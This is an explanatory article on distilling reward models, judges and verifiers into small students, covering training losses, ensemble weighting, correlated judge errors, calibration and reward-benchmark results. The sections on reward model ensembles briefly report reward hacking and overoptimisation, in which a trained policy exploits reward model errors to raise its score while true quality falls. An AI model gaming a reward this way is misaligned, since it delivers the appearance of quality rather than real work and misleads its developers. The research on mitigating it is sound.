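# Distilling reward models, judges and verifiers into small models

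## What are reward models, judges and verifiers, and what is it to distil them?

Reward models, judges and verifiers are models that score the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use them to check, for example, whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or a solution to a maths problem is right, because they can seldom ask a person about each one. The most accurate automatic scores often come from very large models or from an ensemble, which combines the scores of several models. Both are expensive to run on every output, so developers train a small model to reproduce their scores and run it instead. This is called distillation, and the large model or ensemble is the teacher and the small model is the student.

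### Three ways to score a maths answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released a set of 8,500 school-level problems called GSM8K. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? Suppose a language model makes four attempts:

- A: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
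- B: 4 × 12 = 48 cookies, 48 ÷ 16 = 3.
- C: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 10 = 80 cookies, 80 ÷ 16 = 5.
- D: 4 + 2 = 6.

Only A is a proper solution. D has the right number at the end, but by luck.

A **reward model** gives an output a number meant to reflect its quality, or how much people would prefer it. It might give A a score of 2.0, D 0.5, C 0.1 and B −0.7. Developers usually build one from a language model. They replace the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear layer that outputs a single number, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes. The model then needs only one pass over the question and answer, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes takes considerably less computation than generating text. Most reward models score the finished answer, but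 some, called process reward models, score each step. One of these could mark down D's only step even though D's final number is right.

A **judge** is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to give a verdict on an output, often after writing out its reasoning. Given B, a judge might write that each batch holds 24 cookies, not 12, and answer "incorrect". A person can check that reasoning. According to another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reward models that generate text also work better on unfamiliar data than models that output only a number. The drawback is that the judge has to generate its reasoning token by token.

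A **verifier** is any model that developers use to decide whether an output is correct. Both reward models and judges can serve as verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) treats both as functions that take a question and a response and return a score, which is continuous for a reward model and typically discrete for a judge. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained for GSM8K outputs the probability that a solution is correct.

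To train it, Cobbe and colleagues needed gold labels, which are labels treated as true because they come from an expert or an exact check. Their check compared only the final answer with the known one, so D would pass. They acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning get through this way, so even a gold label can be wrong about what matters to a developer.

### What the scores are for

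The simplest use is **best-of-N selection**, which generates N outputs and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. For the four cookie answers scored above, it returns A. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions per problem and found that selecting with a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer each question in four reasoning and maths benchmarks 100 times. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, but at least one of the 100 was right for 91.9% of the questions, so a perfect verifier would raise accuracy to 91.9%.

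Developers also use scores to train a policy, the model that produces the outputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *How2Everything* (2026) uses a small judge, which checks how-to instructions for failures, both to evaluate models and to provide the reward for training them. A third use of scores is filtering data. Someone assembling a training set from model-written solutions would keep A and throw out B and C.

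Engineers also use student judges to monitor systems in service. *SAGE* (2026) describes a student judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that makes tens of millions of evaluations a day. It grades relevance when engineers replay large volumes of user traffic to test a change before launch.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, so the usual training data for a reward model consists of pairs. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a statistical model for paired comparisons in 1952, and it still supplies the standard training objective. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two scores:

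$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one that the labeller rejected. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with $\phi$ standing for its parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the **Bradley–Terry loss**, given in this form by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*:

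$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a labeller prefers A to D. If the model scores A at 2.0 and D at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the model's probability for that choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push A's score up and D's down.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score does not change the result, so a score of 2.0 alone does not mean that an answer is correct. Given four wrong answers, a reward model will still rank one of them first.

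### Why cost drives the practice

Every verifier must process the problem together with each candidate answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 reward models and judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters. With 100 candidates, one question takes 3,300 evaluations, and any reasoning the judges write adds more compute. A single, far smaller student needs only 100 evaluations, and the team reports that it cut the compute for verification by well over 90%.

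One large judge can also be too expensive if the volume is high enough. The *How2Everything* team paid about $15 to evaluate 7,000 examples with OpenAI's GPT-5, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price, ten million evaluations would cost roughly $21,000 a day if run daily. *SAGE* estimates that its teacher costs 92 times as much as its student, and a human judge at least 154 times as much. Zhou and colleagues cite delay, as well as the price of commercial models, as a reason for not using large judges directly.

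Cobbe and colleagues found early evidence that a verifier can be small. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Their explanation was that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell solutions apart, without checking them thoroughly.

### Where distillation comes from

Distillation is older than language models. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) observed that the best classifiers of the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too big and slow for a search engine, a handheld computer or a hearing aid. They compressed such ensembles into small models, usually without losing much performance.

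Ba and Caruana later summarised the procedure in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* The developer passes unlabelled data through the large model, collects its scores, and trains the small model on those scores instead of the original labels. A score used this way is now called a **pseudo-label**, which is a training label that comes from the teacher rather than from a person or an exact check. Some of the 2006 students had a thousandth of their ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana also pointed out that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly will repeat the teacher's mistakes.

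The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that a student can learn from the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times larger chance than of being a carrot. A soft label, which is a probability or a score, keeps this information, while a hard label, which is only yes or no, discards it. In one test, they removed every handwritten 3 from a student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted one internal constant, although they used the test set to choose the adjustment.

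Their speech-recognition experiment is closer to current practice. A single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%. A single network trained on the ensemble's averaged predictions reached 60.8%, which is more than 80% of the improvement, and needed a tenth of the ensemble's computation to run.

### The distillation loss

For a verifier there are only two possible verdicts, and the basic loss is short. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability that an answer is correct and $p$ the student's:

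$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = -\,q \log p \;-\; (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, and it is lowest when $p = q$. If the teacher gives answer C a probability of 0.2, a student that also gives 0.2 has a loss of 0.50, a student at 0.4 has a loss of 0.59, and one at 0.01 has a loss of 0.93. A hard label of "incorrect" would have pushed the student towards 0, because it leaves out the teacher's uncertainty.

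With more than two possible outputs, the loss sums over all of them. Hinton and colleagues also added a temperature $T$. A classifier computes a raw score $z_j$ for each output $j$, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{KD} = -T^2 \sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}} \log p_j^{\text{student}}$$

Raising $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, so small differences among the unlikely outputs affect training more. The factor $T^2$ offsets the smaller gradients that result. If some of the data has gold labels, the developer can add an ordinary loss on them. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving this loss a considerably lower weight than the distillation loss.

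### Distilling a scoring model

*SRR-Judge* (2026) calls distillation a central strategy for building compact judges, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as standard practice for reward models. The method depends on the kind of student.

When the student is a reward model, the teacher chooses between two answers, and the student minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the teacher's choices. The teacher does not have to be a language model at run time. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) compares GPT-4's labels with those of 80 judging programs on 20,000 pairs of answers from two existing datasets. Students with 3 billion parameters scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench, an outside benchmark, when trained on the programs' labels, which cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's.

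Distilling a judge means training a student model to give the same verdicts as its teacher. *How2Everything* collected 73,000 annotations from GPT-5 and trained Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model, on them.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a **cross-encoder** as their student, a model that takes the question and answer as one joined text and outputs a score. It can therefore relate "two dozen" in the question to "4 × 12" in answer B, which is harder for a model that summarises each text separately and compares the summaries. The student has about 400 million parameters, and the pseudo-label it is trained on for each answer is the ensemble's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

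### Agreeing with the teacher and being right

**Fidelity** is how often the student agrees with its teacher, while accuracy is how often its answers are correct. Fidelity is tempting to report because developers can measure it without gold labels, but a student with high fidelity can still be less accurate than its teacher, or more accurate.

Take 1,000 answers on which the teacher gives 900 correct verdicts, and a student that agrees with it on 950. On each of the other 50, one of the two must be right, since there are only two possible verdicts. Everything depends on which:

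| | Teacher right, student wrong | Student right, teacher wrong | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate student | 40 | 10 | 90% | 87% |
| More accurate student | 15 | 35 | 90% | 92% |

Both students have a fidelity of 95%. With this teacher, that means a student's accuracy could be anywhere between 85% and 95%. At a fidelity of 100%, a student's accuracy must equal its teacher's, so the student cannot be better than its teacher, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues observed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021).

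A student can agree with its teacher more often than with human labellers. On a human-labelled test set, the *How2Everything* student agrees with GPT-5 on 90.5% of examples and with the majority of the human labellers on 80.5%. Treating agreement with GPT-5 as accuracy would therefore overstate the student's accuracy by ten percentage points.

Fidelity is also hard to interpret because accurate models agree with each other anyway. Two verifiers that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, give the same verdict on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues suggest distilling a second student from a separate teacher as a control, then checking whether the first student agrees with the original teacher more than the second does.

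*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student language model's performance and its fidelity, measured by how similar its written responses were to the teacher's. Because the study compared written responses, it is only loosely relevant to students that output a verdict.

### Calibration and distribution shift

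A verifier can also put answers in the right order while its probabilities are wrong. **Calibration** measures how closely its probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Best-of-N selection needs only the right order, so a student that halved all of its teacher's probabilities would still pick the same answer to the cookie problem. But a filter set to keep answers above 0.6 would reject them all, because no halved probability can exceed 0.5.

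All of these measurements depend on the data used to make them. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs or labels a model was trained on and those that occur in use. A student trained on verdicts about school arithmetic may later have to score university geometry, or arithmetic solutions from a newer model that writes differently and makes different mistakes. If its fidelity was 95% on the old answers, it may not reach 95% on the new ones.

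## How are many verifiers combined into training labels?

When the teacher is an ensemble, a developer has to combine its scores for each answer into one label before distillation. The simplest ways are a majority vote and an average. A majority vote can be more accurate than any single verifier because the verifiers that are right usually outvote the ones that are wrong. Suppose three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same answer, so it is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such verifiers, it is right 98% of the time.

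This works less well when the verifiers differ in accuracy. Take one verifier that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best verifier alone, because the two weak ones too often outvote it. The remedy is to give better verifiers more weight. If errors are independent and a verifier has the same accuracy $a$ on correct and incorrect answers, the best weight for its vote is the logarithm of its odds of being right, as Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves:

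$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The strong verifier gets a weight of 2.20 and each weak one 0.41, so six weak verifiers would have to agree to outvote the strong one. A verifier that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

Averaging raw scores gives more weight to reward models whose scores span a wider range. If one model's scores run from −20 to 20 and another's from 0 to 1, the first will dominate the average whether or not it is more accurate.

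### How much the weighting matters

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined their 33 reward models and judges into a weighted ensemble called Weaver. They compared it with simpler ways of choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, including majority voting, which takes the most common final answer without using a verifier. The table gives the share of questions for which each method picked a correct answer, both on average across the four benchmarks and on the hardest one, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

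| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The plain average did worse than majority voting, and on GPQA Diamond it did worse than taking the first answer. It trailed Weaver by 18.6 points, but much of that gap probably comes from the choice of verifiers rather than the weighting. The plain average used the ten reward models that rank highest on RewardBench, while Weaver could draw on all 33 verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by between 2.4 and 10.1 points.

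With enough gold labels, finding the weights is easy. The team fitted weighted ensembles on the gold labels of the test questions themselves, and these beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by about 20% on average. Weaver attempts to find good weights without all those labels by using **weak supervision**, a family of statistical methods that infer labels from many imperfect sources.

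### From raw scores to a probability

Weaver starts by putting all the scores on one scale. For each verifier, it maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}$$

It then turns each score into a yes or no vote, where yes means the verifier rates the answer correct. Judges already give such votes. For reward models, the team used a small labelled set, usually 5 to 10 questions per benchmark, to choose the threshold. They also used these labels to estimate the share of answers that are correct, which the last step needs. Voting discards information, since a score just above the threshold counts as much as a score of 1. When the team had plenty of gold labels, a logistic regression on the raw scores beat one on the votes by 2.9 to 6.4 points. With few labels, votes were about as good and more robust.

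Next, Weaver drops verifiers that vote the same way on nearly every answer. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it removes any verifier whose share of yes votes is outside that range. If fewer than 20% are correct, it removes those that vote yes more than 80% of the time, and if more than 80% are correct, it removes those that vote yes less than 20% of the time. In one test, this raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%. The filter uses only how often a verifier votes yes, so it can miss one that often accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The team had already excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets, a step that also requires gold labels.

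The remaining task is to estimate how accurate each verifier is. Two numbers describe a verifier: its true-positive rate $t$, the share of correct answers that it votes yes on, and its false-positive rate $f$, the share of incorrect answers that it votes yes on. Without gold labels nobody can count these directly. Weaver infers them from how often pairs of verifiers vote the same way, and for this it needs an assumption called **conditional independence**:

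$$P(S_1, \dots, S_m \mid Y) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(S_k \mid Y)$$

Here $Y$ is whether the answer is correct and $S_k$ is the vote of verifier $k$. Weaver assumes that, among correct answers, one verifier's vote carries no information about another's, and likewise among incorrect answers. Any agreement between two verifiers must then come from both tracking correctness. Thirty-three verifiers can produce about 8.6 billion patterns of votes, but under this conditional independence Weaver needs only two numbers for each verifier.

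If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are correct, the assumption gives an equation for every pair of verifiers, and each verifier has an equation of its own:

$$P(S_i = 1, S_j = 1) = \pi\, t_i t_j + (1-\pi)\, f_i f_j$$

$$P(S_i = 1) = \pi\, t_i + (1-\pi)\, f_i$$

The left-hand sides are counts from unlabelled data. Weaver sets up similar equations for the other combinations of votes, then uses gradient descent to search for the rates that best fit all of them.

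### An example with three verifiers

With three verifiers, you can solve the equations by hand. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Over many unlabelled answers, verifier 1 votes yes on 55%, verifier 2 on 45% and verifier 3 on 50%. Verifiers 1 and 2 both vote yes on 31% of answers, 1 and 3 on 30%, and 2 and 3 on 25%.

If verifiers 1 and 2 were unrelated, both would vote yes on 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75% of answers. The actual figure is 6.25 points higher. For the other two pairs the excess is 2.5 points. Writing $c_{ij}$ for the excess, the two equations above combine into

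$$c_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)(t_i - f_i)(t_j - f_j)$$

and therefore

$$(t_1 - f_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\, c_{23}} = \frac{0.0625 \times 0.025}{0.25 \times 0.025} = 0.25$$

The gap between verifier 1's two rates is 0.5. Since it votes yes on 55% of answers overall, its true-positive rate must be 0.8 and its false-positive rate 0.3. The same calculation gives the others:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Vote on a new answer |
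|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| Verifier 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | yes |
| Verifier 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no |

The gap could also be −0.5, because a positive number has two square roots. In that case all three verifiers would be worse than chance, and the pattern of agreement would be the same. Weak supervision therefore has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance, which is another reason to remove bad ones beforehand.

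To label the new answer, Weaver applies Bayes' rule. If the answer is correct, the chance of the votes yes, yes, no is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224. If it is incorrect, the chance is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036. With half of all answers correct beforehand, the probability that this one is correct is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.224}{0.5 \times 0.224 + 0.5 \times 0.036} \approx 0.86$$

This probability becomes the student's pseudo-label, and it depends heavily on the share of answers that are correct. If only a fifth are correct, as might happen on a harder set of questions, the same votes from the same verifiers give a probability of 0.61. A developer who kept the 50% figure from an easier set would produce labels that are much too confident.

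If a fourth verifier is an exact copy of verifier 1, it adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 0.86. But the formula multiplies in its vote as new evidence, which raises the probability to 0.94. If a fifth of answers are correct, the copy raises the probability from 0.61 to 0.81.

The copy also distorts the accuracy estimates. Verifier 1 and its copy always agree, and under conditional independence, so much agreement is possible only if both are very accurate. The calculation above, applied to verifier 1, its copy and verifier 2, gives verifier 1 a gap of 0.995 and verifier 2 a gap of 0.25, when both should be 0.5. Weaver would therefore count verifier 1 twice and give its votes far too much weight.

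Exact copies of a verifier are easy to remove, but similar verifiers are not. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that converting scores to votes and dropping verifiers weakened the dependence among those that remained. They also report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the verifiers' scores. This is weak evidence for conditional independence, because two accurate verifiers should have correlated scores, since both track which answers are right. Conditional independence depends on whether the verifiers still agree among answers that are all correct, or all incorrect.

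### Combining reward models during training

Developers who train a policy against several reward models have mostly used simpler rules, which need no estimate of each model's accuracy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three of them. For $k$ reward models giving scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ to the same answer, they are:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

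The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. Suppose five reward models score two answers, with $\lambda$ at 0.5:

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Answer Y | 1.2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The mean ranks X higher because of a single very high score of 3.0, while the other two rules rank Y higher. If that score is a mistake, a policy trained on the mean will learn to produce more answers like X. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer, but it also lets one model that scores too low pull down the combined score of a good answer.

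Both cautious rules require scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee. If all of one reward model's scores were 10 points too high, the minimum would almost never come from that model.

To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained small reward models on its preferences, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among people, and combined them in ensembles of five. With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules ended with better answers than a single reward model. The improvement was up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls, but the minimum and the penalised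 mean did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when the team also added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

The five members had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The seed can explain why one member wrongly gives an answer 3.0 while the others give it 1.0. But if the training data favours long answers, say, all five members are likely to learn to favour them. All five scores for a long, bad answer will then be too high, and so will their minimum. The variance will be small, so the penalty will be small too.

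### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward model ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds outperformed single reward models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting a reward model's errors. In the cases that remained, all the members made similar errors.

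One might expect models from different companies to do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent votes:

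$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are uncorrelated, nine judges count as nine independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so they counted as 2.18. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the count above 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Using models from different developers barely helped. The average correlation between judges was 0.39 across families and 0.44 within a family, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their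 errors more alike.

Some of this overlap could come from ambiguous items, where the judges share a defensible reading that most people did not choose. But ambiguity cannot explain all of it, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. They counted as 2.0 on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses and the gold labels do not depend on a vote.

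Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, which, like Weaver, infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone and assumes conditional independence. It scored 70.7% on the main task, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, and did slightly better than the majority on another task. Across four datasets, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote of the actual judges and that of simulated independent judges.

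This result can be reconciled with Weaver's large gains because the two ensembles were very different. Kohli's judges all had similar error rates on the main task, between 28% and 36%, so weighting could correct little. Weaver's verifiers differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 points, so identifying the good ones could help much more. Weaver's results also measure only best-of-N selection, which can succeed even if shared errors make Weaver's probabilities much too high.

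Those inflated probabilities matter more for a student, because it learns to reproduce them. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A combining rule that assumes independence would therefore label all 319 with near certainty, including the 29 mistakes. A student would learn those mistakes too, since nothing in its training data contradicts them. Labelling more answers with the same ensemble does not help, because it produces more of the same mistakes. The combined label also leaves out how much the verifiers disagreed, which could have served as a warning.

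### What a few gold labels can correct

A developer can fix some of this by collecting a few hundred gold labels and using them to learn how the judges' votes relate to the truth. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared two main ways of doing so with a pool of seven judges.

The more flexible method uses a table with a row for every pattern of votes. If 20 labelled answers received the pattern yes, yes, no, and 15 of them were correct, the table gives new answers with that pattern a probability of about 0.75 of being correct. This method doesn't require the judges to be independent. Duplicating a judge does no harm, because the copy always votes with the original and creates no new patterns. But seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, and a developer with 50 labelled answers will have no examples of most of them.

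The simpler way gives each judge a weight and fits the weights to the gold labels, for example by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k} w_k s_k\Big)$$

With seven judges, this method has only eight numbers to learn. It fits the weights together, so two identical judges can share the weight that one would have had, which avoids the double counting in the three-verifier example. It cannot represent cases where the meaning of one judge's vote depends on how the others voted.

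Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets, fitting them on 20 to 800 labels. The simpler combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were statistically clear, though most of the margins were small. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, the mean squared error with 300 labels was 0.186 for the simpler combinations and 0.203 for the tables. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot responses, both methods had an error of about 0.23. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25, so neither method got much useful information from the judges on that dataset.

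Tables performed best on artificial data where the right label depended on a particular combination of six judges' votes and there were enough labels to cover all the voting patterns. The team found little sign of such dependence in the real datasets, and suggests starting with a strong single judge or a simple weighted combination and moving to a table only if held-out labels show a clear benefit.

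Besides the labels used for fitting, the team used another 200 to 600 gold labels per dataset to rank the judges and choose among the fitted combinations, which brings the total to between 220 and 1,400. That is still few compared with the number of answers in a typical distillation set, and the developer can then apply the fitted combination to any number of unlabelled answers.

This kind of calibration can correct a probability, but it cannot separate answers that received identical votes. The nine judges' unanimous verdicts are right about 91% of the time, so with enough gold labels, calibration could lower the training label for these verdicts from near certainty to 0.91, making the student less overconfident. But the 29 wrong verdicts would get the same 0.91 as the 290 right ones.

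## What should the student be trained to predict?

Once a developer has chosen a teacher, there is still the question of what the student should learn from it. A large language model that compares two answers can pick the better one, but it can also score both, mark them against separate criteria and explain its reasoning. Weaver's student learns one number per answer, the ensemble's probability that the answer is correct. When the teacher is a single large judge, developers choose among five main targets:

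| Target | What it keeps from the teacher | What the student outputs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no preference | Which of two answers is better | One score per answer |
| Score difference | Which is better, and by how much | One score per answer |
| Distribution over scores | The score and how sure the teacher is of it | A probability for each possible score |
| Score for each criterion | What the answer gets right and wrong | Several scores at once |
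| Written reasoning | The teacher's explanation | Often hundreds of tokens, then a verdict |

Written reasoning is the only target that requires the student to generate a long text token by token. The other targets need a single pass through the model, so they all take about as much compute to run as each other.

### Preferences and score differences

The simplest target is the teacher's choice between two answers, which the student learns with the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the student's score for the chosen answer and $r_l$ its score for the rejected one. Almost any teacher can supply this label, including the small judging programs in *Codifying the Judge*. But the label does not record how much better the chosen answer is. If a teacher that scores answers from 1 to 10 gives one pair 9 and 3 and another pair 7 and 6, both pairs get the same label. If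 the student scores the chosen answer 1 point higher in each pair, its loss is 0.31 on both, and training pushes both differences up equally. The loss keeps shrinking as the difference grows, so the student can end up with a wide gap between two answers that the teacher scored nearly equally.

Zhou and colleagues, the team behind *RM-Distiller*, instead train the student to match the difference between the teacher's scores, $s_w$ and $s_l$:

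$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big((r_w - r_l) - (s_w - s_l)\big)^2$$

The targets for the two pairs are now 6 and 1. A student with a difference of 1 on both pairs has a loss of 25 on the first and 0 on the second, so training increases only the first difference.

The student can also be trained on a soft preference, which converts the difference between the same scores into a probability, $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, and uses the cross-entropy loss. This probability is 0.998 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second. Alternatively, the student can learn each answer's score separately by minimising $(r - s)^2$.

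Zhou and colleagues compared these targets using the same student, Qwen 2.5 3B, and two teachers. They took 10,000 instructions, had four other models answer them, and asked each teacher to judge random pairs of answers. The table gives the students' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Target | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3 14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no preference | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Soft preference | 71.6% | 72.5% |
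| Score difference | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Score of each answer | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Teacher itself | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The richer targets all did better than yes/no preferences, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. The best one depended on the teacher, and the team gives no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. The team also tried using the teacher's score difference as a margin in the Bradley–Terry loss for the student to exceed. That added 0.1 points with GPT-4o and 1.0 with Qwen3 14B, less than training the student to match the difference did.

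### A student that learned style

The preference-only student had a more serious problem than its RewardBench average suggests, and it showed up on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). *RM-Bench* tests whether reward models respond to what an answer says or to how it looks. In one example, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" at 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer at 4.66.

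RM-Bench pairs each question with a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On easy items, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one. On normal items the styles match, and on hard items the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

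The student trained on GPT-4o's preferences had this pattern. It was right on 91.9% of easy items, compared with 83.8% for GPT-4o. On hard items it was right only 13.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. To do so much worse than guessing, the student must have been consistently choosing the longer or more formatted answer.

GPT-4o has some of this bias too, since it scores slightly below 50% on hard items. Liu and colleagues found that even leading reward models in 2024 averaged 46.6% on them. But the student's bias was far stronger than its teacher's. Zhou and colleagues prompted the same 3B model to act as a judge before any distillation, and it scored 34.3% on hard items. The two setups are not quite comparable, but training on GPT-4o's preferences seems to have made the model more dependent on style.

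The training pairs are the likely cause. When two different models write the two answers, the answers often differ in length, formatting and phrasing as well as quality. If the better answer is usually also the longer one, a student can predict most of the teacher's choices from length alone, and training on a yes/no label does little to make it learn anything harder.

### How RM-Distiller works

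*RM-Distiller* combines the score-difference loss with two other techniques. One of them, contrastive rewriting, changes the training pairs. The teacher compares a rejected answer with its own answer to the same instruction, explains what is wrong, and corrects the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. In one example, the instruction asks how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer says to use `L[0]`, and the corrected one is the same sentence with `L[-1]`. The student can't tell these apart by length or formatting, so it has to learn that the index matters.

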